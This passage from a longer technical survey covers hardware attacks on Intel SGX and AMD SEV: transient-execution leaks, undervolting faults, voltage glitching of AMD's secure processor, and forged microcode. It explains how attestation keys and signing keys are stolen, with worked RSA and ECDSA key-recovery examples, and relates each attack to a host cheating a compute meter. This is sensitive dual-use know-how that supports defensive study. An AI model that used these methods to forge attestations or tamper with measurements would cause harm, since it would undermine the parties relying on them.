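As with Foreshadow, better enclave code could not have prevented the theft. CacheOut can read an enclave's memory while the enclave is idle, so it also defeats defenses that run inside the enclave and watch for signs of attack. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no criminal use, but this attack, too, leaves nothing in the usual system logs.

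The researchers reported CacheOut to Intel in October 2019, and they and Intel agreed to make the first results on SGX public on 27 January 2020. Intel had not released a fix by then and scheduled the microcode for 9 June 2020. In the meantime, a verifier could require the newest version of everything and still accept a machine whose owner could steal its attestation key. Intel could not start a TCB recovery before June because verifiers had no newer version to require.

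After the update, Intel planned a TCB recovery that would invalidate all earlier attestation keys, as it had done after Foreshadow. The recovery could work because SGAxe, like Foreshadow, did not expose the processor's master secret. But despite two years of patches since Foreshadow, SGAxe had again given attackers an attestation key.

### What the break meant for Signal and Town Crier

To see what a stolen attestation key would do in practice, Van Schaik and colleagues studied two services that depend on SGX for different things.

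The messaging app Signal used an SGX enclave to tell people which of their contacts had Signal accounts without revealing their address books to Signal's servers. The app checked an attestation statement before sending any phone numbers, but someone who controlled the server and held a stolen attestation key could pass off an ordinary program as the enclave and record the numbers. The messages themselves did not depend on SGX, since phones encrypt them for each other. The attack therefore threatened users' contact lists, which they would have had to reveal to the server anyway without SGX.

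Forged attestations were a greater threat to Town Crier, which supplies data from websites to smart contracts. These are programs that run on a blockchain and cannot fetch web pages themselves. Chainlink, a cryptocurrency project then worth about 1.5 billion dollars, had acquired Town Crier. An enclave opens an encrypted connection to a website, reads data such as a share price or the status of a flight, and signs the result. Most of this data is public, so the value of the service lies in the signature. A host with a forged attestation could pass off its own signing key as the enclave's and falsely report that a flight was cancelled, and an insurance contract on the blockchain would pay out.

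Even if a verifier asks several enclaves and takes the majority answer, an attacker with one stolen key can forge all the answers unless the verifier uses EPID's linkable mode.

A compute meter is in the same position as Town Crier, except that its host may have a stronger motive to cheat. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that designers should plan for a broken enclave and build services that withstand it. For Town Crier or a meter, this would mean checking the number in some way that does not go through the enclave.

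### A leak between cores, and Downfall

Van Schaik and colleagues released SGAxe together with CrossTalk, an attack by VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam. CacheOut works only when the attacker and the victim use the same processor core, but CrossTalk samples a staging buffer that all the cores share, making it the first transient-execution attack to work across cores. Turning off hyper-threading does not stop CrossTalk.

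Among the data in the staging buffer are the results of the processor's random number instruction, the only source of randomness that SGX trusts. This matters to any program that signs its output. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer hashes the message to a number *h*, picks a one-time random number *k*, computes a value *r* from it, and publishes *r* together with

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

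where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone can compute *h* from the message. If an attacker also learns *k*, the only unknown left is the private key:

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

An attacker who reads the random number an enclave used to sign one log entry can sign every later entry without reading the signing key.

In August 2023 Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, disclosed Downfall, another leak in Intel's processors, a year after reporting it to Intel. Downfall exploits the "gather" instruction, which programs use to collect values from scattered places in memory into one wide register. The processor speeds this up with an internal buffer that both threads on a core share, and cancelled gather instructions could pass on data that another program had left there. Downfall affected Intel processors from the sixth generation to the eleventh, including server chips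 with SGX, and overwriting the buffers that earlier attacks exploited did not prevent it. Intel's microcode update stops cancelled gather instructions from passing data on, and Intel estimated that some programs that rely heavily on gather would lose up to half their speed.

### Skyfall: leftovers from a virtual machine that fails to start

AMD's processors had escaped most of these leaks until researchers from Microsoft and ETH Zurich tested how well modern processors keep programs, operating systems and virtual machines apart. In June 2024 they reported a group of flaws to AMD, which called them Transient Scheduler Attacks. The flaws became public on 8 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD acknowledged that an attacker might infer data by timing instructions, and The Hacker News gives one of the flaws a severity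 score of 5.6 out of 10. Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026, builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks.

The weakness is in how AMD's processors search the L1 cache. The address of a piece of data determines a group of slots, and the data can sit in any of them. Checking every slot on every read would take time and power, so the processor predicts the right one by computing a short hash of the address, called a microtag, and looking in the slot whose stored microtag matches. It can start this lookup before it has finished translating the program's address into a physical one, and it compares the full physical address afterwards. Since a microtag is short, different addresses can share one, and then the processor looks in a slot that holds someone else's data. The later comparison detects the mismatch, but by then other instructions may already have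 started to use the wrong value.

Before Skyfall, researchers had exploited only microtags that the processor computed from virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL*, the team's project page, reports that the processor also computes them from physical addresses and from addresses internal to the chip. This widens the attack a good deal, because some of the most sensitive reads use physical addresses. A hypervisor can't read such data directly, but it can choose a virtual address whose microtag matches that of the data, and so direct the faulty guess to the slot that holds it.

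This works only if the data is still in the cache, and the clean-up meant to remove it had a gap. When a hypervisor starts or resumes a protected virtual machine, the processor loads the machine's saved registers from encrypted memory. The team made the start fail on purpose. By the time it failed, the processor had already put part of the saved state in the cache, and it returned control to the hypervisor without the usual clean-up, so the hypervisor could read what remained. The secret gets into the cache without the virtual machine running any instructions, as in SGAxe's attack on idle enclaves.

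The researchers recovered a virtual machine's saved registers and, from a test machine, the key to its encrypted disk. To get the disk key, they changed the test machine's operating system to pause when the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use a tool called SEV-Step to single-step the virtual machine and stop it at the same moment. This is plausible, but it is a longer attack than the one they carried out. Skyfall gives much more restricted access to the rest of the virtual machine's memory.

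*SKYFALL* also reports recovering decrypted AMD microcode updates from the same processors, along with data from System Management Mode, a processor mode for firmware that the operating system cannot inspect.

Skyfall does not leak AMD's attestation key. Unlike Intel's, that key sits in a separate secure processor, which a leak from the main processor's cache does not reach. Skyfall also cannot change anything in the virtual machine or falsify its attestation report, unlike Mior, an attack that other researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the same week.

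A meter in a confidential virtual machine would still be at risk. All or part of its private key must pass through the registers each time it signs a reading. If the host recovers the key from them, it can sign any reading, and verifiers will trust the signature because the attestation report is genuine. The damage is limited to that virtual machine and lasts until the meter generates a new key.

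Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor but not physical access. AMD excludes many side channels from SEV-SNP's threat model but treated this one as a flaw to fix. It assigned Skyfall the identifier CVE-2026-40671 and lists corrected microcode dated 12 August 2026, three months before the disclosure. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. AMD tells customers to get the update from their server's manufacturer. Customers who rent a confidential virtual machine depend on the cloud company to install it, and can confirm the installation only if the fix raises a version number in the attestation report.

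## Plundervolt and VoltPillager: causing errors by lowering the voltage (2019–2021)

In 2019, three research teams separately found that an administrator could make an Intel processor compute wrong answers inside an SGX enclave by briefly lowering the processor's supply voltage. Foreshadow and SGAxe, by contrast, read secrets from a processor that was computing correctly. A team from Birmingham, Leuven and Graz reported the voltage flaw to Intel first, in June, and named its attack Plundervolt.

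### Why software can change the voltage

The power that a chip spends on computing rises with its clock frequency *f* and with the square of its voltage *V*:

P ∝ f · V²

Cutting the voltage by a tenth at the same frequency saves about a fifth of the power a processor uses to switch its transistors. To limit heat and electricity use, a processor lowers its frequency and voltage when it has little to do and raises them when it gets busy.

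A processor works at a given frequency only within a certain range of voltages, so Intel's processors normally change frequency and voltage together. But Intel's Core processors also had an undocumented control that let an administrator change the voltage alone. Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues (2019) note in *V0LTpwn* that tuning programs for computer enthusiasts, including Intel's own Extreme Tuning Utility, rely on this control. Many laptop owners lower the voltage a little to keep their machines from overheating.

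Lowering the voltage too far causes errors because signals move through the circuits more slowly and may not arrive before the next clock tick. The signals in a multiplication probably have a longer path than those in an addition, so at some voltages products come out wrong while the rest of the processor keeps working. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues offer this as a conjecture in *Plundervolt*, and it fits their tests, in which multiplications and the processor's built-in AES instructions failed, but additions, subtractions and shifts did not.

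In the first Plundervolt demonstration, an enclave multiplied the same two numbers in a loop that would end only if the result changed. The loop should have run forever, but lowering the voltage made it end, and in that configuration the same single bit was wrong every time. Other multiplications gave results with up to five neighboring bits flipped, or with all of the highest bits flipped.

The voltage had to fall by 100 to 260 millivolts for less than a tenth of a second. One laptop chip that normally ran at 0.78 volts made its first error at 0.68. Larger drops caused errors more often. On another chip, one multiplication failed about once in a billion tries at 130 millivolts below normal and once in 500,000 at 146, and the computer crashed at 161. The right setting also varied with temperature, and even between chips of the same model, so an attacker has to find it by trial and error on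 each machine.

All nine SGX processors the team tested were vulnerable. The one server chip they tried, an older Xeon without SGX, did not respond to the voltage control. Intel (2019) listed its sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and several families of small Xeon server chips as affected. It scored the flaw at 7.9 out of 10, with a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity, whereas the integrity impact of Foreshadow's enclave flaw had been rated low.

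### Why the memory checks did not notice

Researchers had considered SGX immune to errors caused by software, largely because of how it handled Rowhammer, an older attack that flips bits in a memory module by rapidly accessing neighboring rows. If a bit flips in an enclave's memory, the data no longer matches its authentication code and the processor halts the whole machine, so the attacker can cause only a crash.

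Plundervolt causes the error earlier, inside the processor. The processor multiplies two numbers, gets a wrong product, and only then encrypts it and computes the authentication code. The code is valid for the wrong number, so every later integrity check succeeds. Attestation does not detect the attack either, because the launch measurement covers the enclave's software, which the attacker has not changed.

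Intel processors also have a general system for catching hardware failures, called the Machine Check Architecture. Kenjar and colleagues tested it by lowering the voltage step by step. At first it corrected the errors. At a slightly lower voltage, results went wrong without any alarm. About 5 millivolts below that, the computer became unstable, so an attacker has to keep the voltage within this narrow range.

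### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

RSA, a common signature scheme, depends on two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. The signer publishes their product *N* and a number *e*, and keeps a number *d* private. The signature on a message *m* is

s = m^d mod N

and anyone can check it by computing s^e mod N, which gives back *m*. Working out *d* requires the two primes, and RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split *N* into them.

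Most software computes the signature modulo *p* and again modulo *q*, then combines the two results, which is up to four times as fast as computing it directly. If exactly one of the two results is wrong, an attacker can compute the private key from the signature. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, but the calculation also works with p = 11 and q = 13, so that N = 143. Let e = 7 and d = 103, and let the message be 5.

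1. The signature leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and a remainder of 8 when divided by 13. The only number below 143 that fits both is 125, which is the correct signature.
2. The attacker lowers the voltage during the first half of the work, and it comes out as 6 instead of 4. The second half is still 8. The enclave combines them and releases 138.
3. The attacker checks the signature with the public key and finds that 138^7 mod 143 = 96. A correct signature would have given 5.
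4. Because the second half was right, 96 and 5 leave the same remainder when divided by 13, so their difference is a multiple of 13. Because the first half was wrong, the difference is not a multiple of 11. The greatest common divisor of the difference and *N* is therefore one of the secret primes:

gcd(96 − 5, 143) = gcd(91, 143) = 13

5. Dividing 143 by 13 gives the other prime, 11, and with both primes the attacker can compute *d*.

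A computer finds the greatest common divisor almost instantly, even for very large numbers. The attack is more than twenty years old and was first used on small embedded chips. Murdock and colleagues applied it to an enclave based on Intel's example code with a 2048-bit key. They first kept the voltage low throughout, which gave a useless result, presumably because both halves were wrong. When they instead restored the voltage a third of the way through, they recovered the key from a single faulty signature.

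This is a serious problem for measurement code that signs its readings with RSA. The attacker needs the message, the public key and one faulty signature, and a meter sends all three to outsiders in normal operation.

### AES keys and errors in bug-free code

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts a 16-byte block in ten rounds. Intel's processors have an instruction that performs one round, and Intel's SGX toolkit uses it to seal data. At low voltage this instruction sometimes flipped a single bit. The fault could hit any round, but the attack needed one in round 8, which took five attempts on average. In one example, one wrong byte in round 8 became four wrong bytes by round 9 and sixteen by round 10. How the error spreads depends on the key, so an attacker who compares the faulty ciphertext with the correct one for the same input can rule out almost every key. In one case 595 candidates remained,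 few enough to test one by one. The whole attack took a couple of minutes.

Murdock and colleagues also caused errors in the instructions that derive an enclave's keys and authenticate reports between enclaves on the same machine. A wrong key by itself only makes attestation fail, but the processor computes these keys from its master secret, and the errors tended to produce the same wrong key each time, even after a restart. The team warned that such errors might reveal something about the master secret, and left the question for later work. Intel issued new keys after Foreshadow, but doing so would not repair such a leak.

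Code that handles no keys is vulnerable too. When a program looks up item number *i* in a list, it computes the item's address as

start of the list + i × size of one item

If the product is wrong, the address can fall outside the enclave, in memory that the host controls. The researchers wrote an enclave that keeps a list of approved software authors and decides whose enclaves may start. They made it read a forged entry from outside, and it approved an author who was not on the list. They almost always got a usable error in fewer than 100 tries. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in a magazine article also called *Plundervolt*, describe the reverse, where an enclave writes a secret, such as a stored fingerprint, to memory outside.

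These demonstrations needed favorable conditions. The list had about 530,000 entries, because products of small numbers rarely failed before the computer crashed. The item size could not be a power of two, since compilers usually handle those sizes without multiplying. The researchers also had their enclave reveal its position in the list, which a real attacker would have to work out through a side channel. In a second type of attack, a wrong product makes an enclave reserve too little memory and then overwrite neighboring data. For this attack, the researchers observed the wrong product on a real processor, then wrote it into the program by hand. They did show that an attacker can break bug-free code, but only if the code contains a suitable multiplication.

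### V0LTpwn and VoltJockey

Two other teams reached the same result while Intel was still preparing its fix. Researchers from Darmstadt and Irvine reported V0LTpwn in early August 2019, and a team from Maryland and Tsinghua sent Intel a paper on VoltJockey later that month. The second team first used VoltJockey against TrustZone, the protected area in ARM's phone processors, and later used it to cause errors in an AES program in an SGX enclave.

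Kenjar and colleagues caused errors in vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. They ran a second program on the core's other thread to heat the core and compete for its circuits, which made errors more frequent. In one test, an enclave combined two fixed numbers and compared the result with the correct answer. On the most fault-prone cores, it took the code path for a wrong answer in 99% of runs.

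The team then attacked an enclave that checks message authentication codes with Intel's SGX version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. On one core of an eighth-generation processor, the hash came out wrong in up to 99% of the checks. The most error-prone core of a seventh-generation processor reached 34%, and some other cores hardly failed at all, so an attacker has to test the cores first. A wrong hash makes the enclave reject a valid message. Getting a forged message accepted this way is far less likely, because the wrong hash would have to match one particular value. But a test harness also compares results with expected answers, and a host operator who wants a low score only needs correct answers to look wrong.

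### Intel's fix

Intel and the researchers disclosed the flaw on 10 December 2019. The fix combines new BIOS versions that switch off the voltage control at startup with a microcode update that includes the control's status in attestation. The processor also derives different sealing and attestation keys depending on whether the control is on or off, as it does for hyper-threading. Intel carried out a TCB recovery, and its attestation service now returns "configuration needed" for a machine whose control is still on.

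Computer makers had to distribute the new BIOS, and Intel could not force them to. In 2020, researchers at Birmingham installed the latest BIOS on three test machines and found that two still allowed undervolting. Some owners did not want the fix because it stopped them from undervolting to keep their computers cool. *Minefield*, by Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, cites online guides that recommended going back to an older BIOS. ArchWiki, a manual written by Linux users, says that owners of older Intel chips can usually work around the lock on undervolting. Intel says on a support page last reviewed in May 2026 that it knows of no real-world use of the flaw.

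A verifier therefore can't assume that an up-to-date machine is safe, and has to check its attestation status. If it accepts "configuration needed" to avoid turning honest users away, it also accepts machines whose owners can deliberately cause errors.

Murdock and colleagues considered the fix incomplete because it blocked only one way to change the voltage, and they thought other power-management features might allow it too. They also noticed that the connection between the processor and the chip that supplies its voltage appeared to have no authentication.

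### VoltPillager: $30 of hardware

Since Intel's sixth generation, the processor has drawn its voltage from a separate regulator chip on the motherboard. The processor requests the voltage it needs over a small bus, and nothing in the messages proves who sent them. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) worked out the message format and connected a microcontroller board costing about $30 to the bus. The regulator carried out the board's commands as if they had come from the processor.

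This attack does not use the software control, so Intel's fix does not stop it. On an Intel-made computer with the control switched off, the researchers used the calculation described above to recover an RSA key from an enclave. On another computer, they attacked an unmodified file-encryption enclave that Microsoft supplies as an example with its Open Enclave toolkit. They caused a usable error in less than 15 seconds and computed the AES key in about two minutes.

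The board also let the researchers time the errors more precisely. After a software command, the voltage takes at least 500,000 processor cycles to change, and the exact moment varies. With the board, they caused an error in a long loop of multiplications in 53 of 60 attempts. In three-quarters of the successful attempts, the error fell within 300 rounds of the same point in the loop.

Chen and colleagues also found a new kind of error. At low voltage, a value on its way to memory sometimes arrived a few cycles late, so the next instruction read the old value. In one test, a program added one to a number and then subtracted one, and the addition had no effect. In another, an enclave was supposed to limit a length to four before filling part of a list. The check read an old value, the length stayed at seven, and the enclave wrote past the limit. The researchers ran this second test on a laptop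 without Intel's fix and lowered the voltage through software, so the new errors did not depend on the board.

Lost additions threaten a compute meter more directly than wrong multiplication results, because a meter mostly adds to a running total. If an addition has no effect, the total is too low, and the meter signs it with its genuine key. The researchers saw this outside any enclave, in a tight loop written to expose errors. To take a useful amount off a real total, an attacker would have to make the right instruction fail many times without crashing the machine or corrupting anything else the meter needs, so stealing the signing key would be easier.

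The team reported VoltPillager to Intel on 13 March 2020. Intel replied on 5 May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was out of scope for SGX, and that it would not address the issue further. Chen and colleagues pointed out that many researchers had assumed SGX would protect against a cloud company with access to its own hardware, and that companies selling SGX services had made similar claims.

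The researchers doubted that authentication on the bus would help, because an attacker could bypass the regulator's control chip or replace the regulator. They thought it more promising for the processor to monitor its own voltage and stop if it falls too low, as smartcards do. The voltage readings that Intel's processors already offer are too slow for this, because they update about a thousand times a second and a drop can be over in 20 microseconds. AMD's processors also rely on an external regulator, and researchers later used voltage drops to attack AMD's secure processor.

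On some servers, an attacker can reach the regulator without opening the case. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, found that the regulator on certain server motherboards is also connected to a second bus, used for power management, and that software with administrator rights can send commands over it. They used it to corrupt SGX enclaves despite Intel's fix, without the password of the server's management controller. They also found that raising the voltage too far could permanently damage Xeon processors. They informed Supermicro, which made the boards, and believe that its twelfth generation is not vulnerable. The attack needs only the administrator rights that Intel says SGX can withstand, and it doesn't use the processor's own voltage control, whose status appears in attestation.

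The survey *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) describes another way to lower the voltage. Some chips combine a processor with circuits that software can reconfigure. An attacker can make those circuits draw power in bursts, which lowers the processor's voltage. In the studies the survey covers, researchers had tried this only on ordinary programs, not on enclaves.

### Checking results inside the enclave

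Developers can also make an enclave check its own results. For RSA, the enclave verifies each signature before releasing it. In the example above, it would compute 138^7 mod 143, get 96 instead of 5, and withhold the faulty signature that the attacker needs. The check is fast because the public exponent is usually small, and some libraries, such as mbed TLS, do it by default. The signing functions in Intel's SGX toolkit did not take the public key as an input, so adding the check might have required Intel to change how developers call them. For AES, the enclave can decrypt the result and compare it with the input, but this doubles the time.

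General-purpose code is much harder to protect. Murdock and colleagues counted 23 multiplications in the supporting code of a minimal enclave built with Intel's toolkit, and 203 in the corresponding part of Microsoft's. A developer would have to consider what happens if any of them goes wrong. Smartcard makers avoid the problem by running the same code on two identical processors that constantly compare results, but this would be too expensive for an ordinary computer. Murdock and colleagues suggested running the code on both threads of one core instead and comparing the results.

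Minefield adds the checks automatically. Kogler and colleagues tested Intel's instructions and confirmed that multiplications are the most likely to fail. They modified a compiler to scatter extra multiplications with known answers through the enclave's code. If the voltage drops, one of these traps will probably give a wrong answer, which the enclave can detect. With a trap after every one or two instructions, Minefield stopped 99% of the known attacks, but enclaves took about two and a half times as long to run. The rest of the computer was unaffected, and its owner could keep the voltage control. The defense assumes that an attacker cannot use single-stepping to undervolt one chosen instruction and miss the traps around it, and that a voltage drop caused by hardware, as in VoltPillager, produces the same kinds of errors as one caused by software.

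The enclave also has to respond to any error it detects. If it simply stops, the host can restart it and try again. SGX has no built-in protection against such replays, so a restarted enclave may have no record of earlier attacks.

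## Attacks on AMD's security processor: from voltage glitches to the root key (2021–2026)

AMD's attestation key sits in the secure processor, where Skyfall can't reach it, so forging AMD's attestation reports requires breaking into that processor. Researchers in Berlin did this in 2021 by briefly lowering the processor's voltage. In 2026, Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did it on one generation of server chips using only software.

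### The start-up chain

The secure processor is an ARM core on the same piece of silicon as the main cores, and it starts before they do.

1. It runs the boot ROM, a program that AMD builds into the silicon and cannot change afterwards.
2. The boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash in the ROM.
3. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader, the first piece of firmware that AMD can update, and starts it.
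4. The bootloader prepares the memory and other hardware, then checks and loads the SEV firmware.

The host can rewrite the flash chip, so these checks are all that keeps foreign code out.

The SEV firmware helps set up the Reverse Map Table. It also writes and signs the attestation reports, and no other part of the machine checks whether they are true. An attacker who can run code on the secure processor can therefore sign any report, or copy the secrets from which the signing key is derived.

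Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, used firmware bugs to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's first generation of EPYC server chips. AMD fixed the bugs, but the chips still accepted the old firmware, and a key from one machine could be used to attack machines without the bugs. By 2021 nobody had published a comparable bug for the next two generations.

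### A voltage drop at the right moment

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren et al. (2021) ran their own firmware on AMD's secure processor without exploiting a firmware bug. They replaced AMD's public key on the flash chip with their own and added firmware they had signed. They then lowered the processor's voltage while the boot ROM was checking the key's hash. The boot ROM normally stops if the hash doesn't match, but if the voltage drop disturbed the check in the right way, it accepted the key and ran their firmware.

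Like the VoltPillager team, the Berlin researchers sent their own commands to the voltage regulator on the motherboard. VoltPillager had to cause an error in a running enclave without crashing the machine, but the Berlin researchers could restart the server after a crash because no virtual machine was running yet.

To find the right moment, the researchers recorded the traffic between the processor and the flash chip. During a normal start, the processor loaded the public key, paused briefly and then loaded more data. When the researchers changed one unimportant bit of the key, the processor loaded nothing after the pause, so it had to be checking the key during the pause. The number of signals before the pause depended only on the size of the key, so a small microcontroller could count them and time the voltage drop in steps of 12.5 nanoseconds. The microcontroller sent the voltage regulator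 a command to drop to a level at which the secure processor could not work. Before the voltage fell that far, it sent a second command to return to normal.

The microcontroller board cost about $30 and the device for rewriting the flash chip about $12. These prices are typical of the method. In *SoK*, a survey of fault injection, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that voltage or clock glitching costs $50 to $600 and that lasers cost up to $50,000 or more. Their examples of devices broken by such glitches include a smart meter.

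AMD calls its processor designs Zen 1 to Zen 5, and the main server chips built on them have the code names Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and Turin. Buhren and Krachenfels attacked one chip from each of the first three generations. With the best settings they found, the results were:

| Chip | Generation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 | Zen 1 (Naples) | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% |
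| EPYC 7272 | Zen 2 (Rome) | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% |
| EPYC 72F3 | Zen 3 (Milan) | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% |

An attacker needs only one success, and the microcontroller could make about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. For each new chip, the researchers spent about 30 minutes narrowing the settings by hand, and an automatic search then found a first success in less than six hours. After that, they report an average wait for a success of 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip. Successes came at irregular intervals, so an attacker cannot be sure how long a particular attack will take.

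The researchers extracted the keys that identify all three chips to SEV customers. As proof, they published signatures of their paper's title that anyone can check against AMD's certificates. On the Zen 2 chip, they also ran altered SEV firmware that let the host use SEV's debugging commands, which decrypt a virtual machine's memory, even when the customer had forbidden them. The launch measurement covers the customer's software but not the secure processor's firmware, so attestation still succeeds on such a machine.

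An attacker does not need physical access to the server that runs the victim's virtual machine, because the key from any SEV chip will work, including a chip bought for the purpose. Buhren and Krachenfels also describe how a forged report could expose a virtual machine on SEV-SNP. A customer can appoint a migration agent, a second virtual machine that moves the first between servers and holds the key to its memory in transit. An attacker could use a forged report to persuade the customer to accept an agent that the attacker controls.

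AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. It cannot repair the boot ROM in chips it has already sold. For future chips, Buhren and Krachenfels suggested circuits that monitor the voltage, and a boot ROM that repeats its most important checks.

In 2023 members of the same group used the glitch on personal computers to attack the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and records the software that a computer has started. On many AMD machines the TPM is a program on the secure processor, not a separate chip. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, one of them in a laptop, and extracted the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. An attacker needs two to three hours with the computer and less than $200 of equipment. The secret gave the researchers every key the TPM held, including the key to a disk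 encrypted with Windows BitLocker in its default mode. If the owner has also set a PIN, BitLocker is only as strong as the PIN, because the attacker can get around the TPM's limit on wrong guesses. If an activity log keeps its signing key in such a TPM, an attacker can extract that key too.

### Keys bound to the firmware version

AMD responded to the 2019 theft with SEV-SNP's version-bound key. To derive the key for version *v*, the boot ROM hashes the root seed 255 − *v* times.

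In a toy example, the version numbers run from 0 to 5, the root seed is 37, and the hash squares a two-digit number and keeps the last two digits.

| Version | Calculation | Secret the firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Root seed, no hashing | 37 |
| 4 | 37² = 1369 | 69 |
| 3 | 69² = 4761 | 61 |
| 2 | 61² = 3721 | 21 |
| 1 | 21² = 441 | 41 |
| 0 | 41² = 1681 | 81 |

Suppose a thief exploits a bug in version 2 and steals the number 21. Squaring it gives 41 and then 81, the secrets of versions 1 and 0, which verifiers should reject anyway. To sign as version 3, the thief needs a number whose square ends in 21. In this toy example, the thief can easily find the four candidates, 11, 39, 61 and 89. The real chip uses SHA-384, whose 384-bit output makes such a search infeasible. However, a thief who learns 37 can compute every other number in the table.

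The real chip also links the hash chains of its firmware layers. When it reaches the bootloader's version, it puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes again, and the output starts the next layer's chain. The zeros keep the two chains separate. After the last layer, the chip turns the result into the signing key.

Someone who controls an old bootloader therefore also controls everything below it. In the toy example, the thief with the number 21 could make a valid key for "bootloader 2, SEV firmware 5". Buhren and Krachenfels do not count this as a flaw, because the report still shows the old bootloader. But a verifier has to set a minimum version for every layer, because the thief's reports will pass if it checks only the SEV firmware.

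The scheme did not stop the glitch attack, because the boot ROM reads the version number from the bootloader file. AMD's signature normally protects that number, but an attacker who has made the chip accept a different key can sign a file with any number in it. Buhren and Krachenfels used 255, so the boot ROM hashed the root seed 255 − 255 = 0 times and released it unchanged. From the seed, they computed the Zen 3 chip's keys for every possible combination of versions. New firmware cannot replace the stolen seed, because the chip stores it in fuses, tiny links that the factory burns to record bits permanently.

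They suggested replacing the version number in the calculation with a hash of the firmware itself. An attacker's program would then receive a secret derived from its own hash, which couldn't be used to impersonate AMD's firmware. But every firmware update would change the key, even one that fixes no security flaw. A host could also no longer report an older firmware version than the one it runs, as AMD allows for compatibility.

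### EntrySign: forged microcode

In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that its processors accepted forged microcode. A host administrator could load it from outside the virtual machines, without physical access.

The processor checks an RSA signature on each microcode update. The signature covers only a short fingerprint of the update, so the check is secure only if nobody can make a second update with the same fingerprint. Designers normally use a cryptographic hash for this purpose. AMD used CMAC, a function meant for two parties who share a secret key. Leaving aside a special rule for the last block, CMAC divides the data into 16-byte blocks and computes

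C_i = AES_K(C_{i−1} ⊕ M_i)

where M_i is block number *i*, K is the key, and the last C is the fingerprint. Someone who knows K can also run AES backwards. An attacker who has written part of a malicious update can add the block

M_i = C_{i−1} ⊕ AES_K⁻¹(X)

which sets C_i to any chosen value X. If X is the value that AMD's genuine update has at the same point, and the rest of the two updates is identical, the fingerprints match, and AMD's signature fits both.

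Every processor needs K to check updates, so extracting it from one chip exposes every chip that uses the same key. Google researchers reported that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in the CMAC specification from NIST, the US standards institute (quoted in Solar Designer, 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*). AMD had reused that key until at least Zen 4.

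Google's team named the flaw EntrySign. The team's public demonstration makes the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time, but marks the result as invalid so that correctly written programs ignore it. A real attacker would leave out the mark. If a meter in a confidential virtual machine then used the known number as the nonce in an ECDSA signature, the attacker could compute the meter's private key from that signature.

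AMD sent a fix to computer makers on 17 December 2024. ASUS mentioned the fix in the notes for a motherboard update in January, and Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products in April. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash and includes new secure processor firmware, which installs the corrected check before the main cores can load a forged update.

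AMD raised the version number of the SEV firmware, and customers can require at least version 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. An unpatched machine should not be able to sign a report with those numbers, because the signing keys are tied to the version and it lacks the newer ones. In August 2025, AMD (2025) listed another flaw in how its processors load microcode that could let an administrator install a malicious update, so these minimum versions are unlikely to be enough for long.

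### MilanLaunchy: a jump into rejected code

On Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, an attacker can forge even the version number. The attack begins with a flaw that AMD announced in November 2021. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2021-26315 (GCVE-0-2021-26315)* (2021) says only that the boot ROM did not sufficiently check firmware after decrypting it, and that an attacker might run code on the secure processor. Shen and Qin were the first to show publicly how to do this, in MilanLaunchy, published in May 2026.

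AMD encrypted some of Milan's early firmware. The signature covers the encrypted file, and the boot ROM does not check the decrypted result. The flash chip also holds the decryption key, encrypted and authenticated with a second key in the boot ROM. The ROM key is the same in every Milan processor, so someone who extracts it from one chip can replace the decryption key on any Milan server. The signature stays valid because the encrypted file has not changed, but the boot ROM decrypts it into something different.

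The wrong key produces random bytes. Shen and Qin searched for a key that turned the first four bytes into a single instruction, a jump to another place in memory. This takes about 2³² tries, or a few minutes on average. Controlling two instructions would take about 2⁶⁴ tries, which is infeasible.

Shen and Qin also needed to plant a program for the jump to land on. The boot ROM copies the main bootloader into the secure processor's memory before checking its signature. If the check fails, the ROM loads a recovery bootloader without erasing the rejected copy. Shen and Qin put their own program in the main position and a genuine old bootloader in the recovery position. The ROM rejected their program, accepted the old bootloader, decrypted it with the wrong key and ran the first instruction, which jumped to their program, still in memory.

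They tested this on an EPYC 7413 with a Tyan motherboard, rewriting the flash chip through the server's management controller. The server then started Linux normally, and their code on the secure processor could write stolen data into ordinary memory for Linux to read. The glitch attack had needed probes on the motherboard to get data out.

AMD's 2021 fix prevents MilanLaunchy alone from revealing the keys of newer firmware versions, as Shen and Qin confirmed. In that fix, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. Milan still accepts the old firmware, so an attacker can always reinstall it and run code. But the boot ROM gives that code only the secret for the old version, so the attacker is like the thief with a low number in the toy example.

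### BadFuse: reading the seed by writing to it

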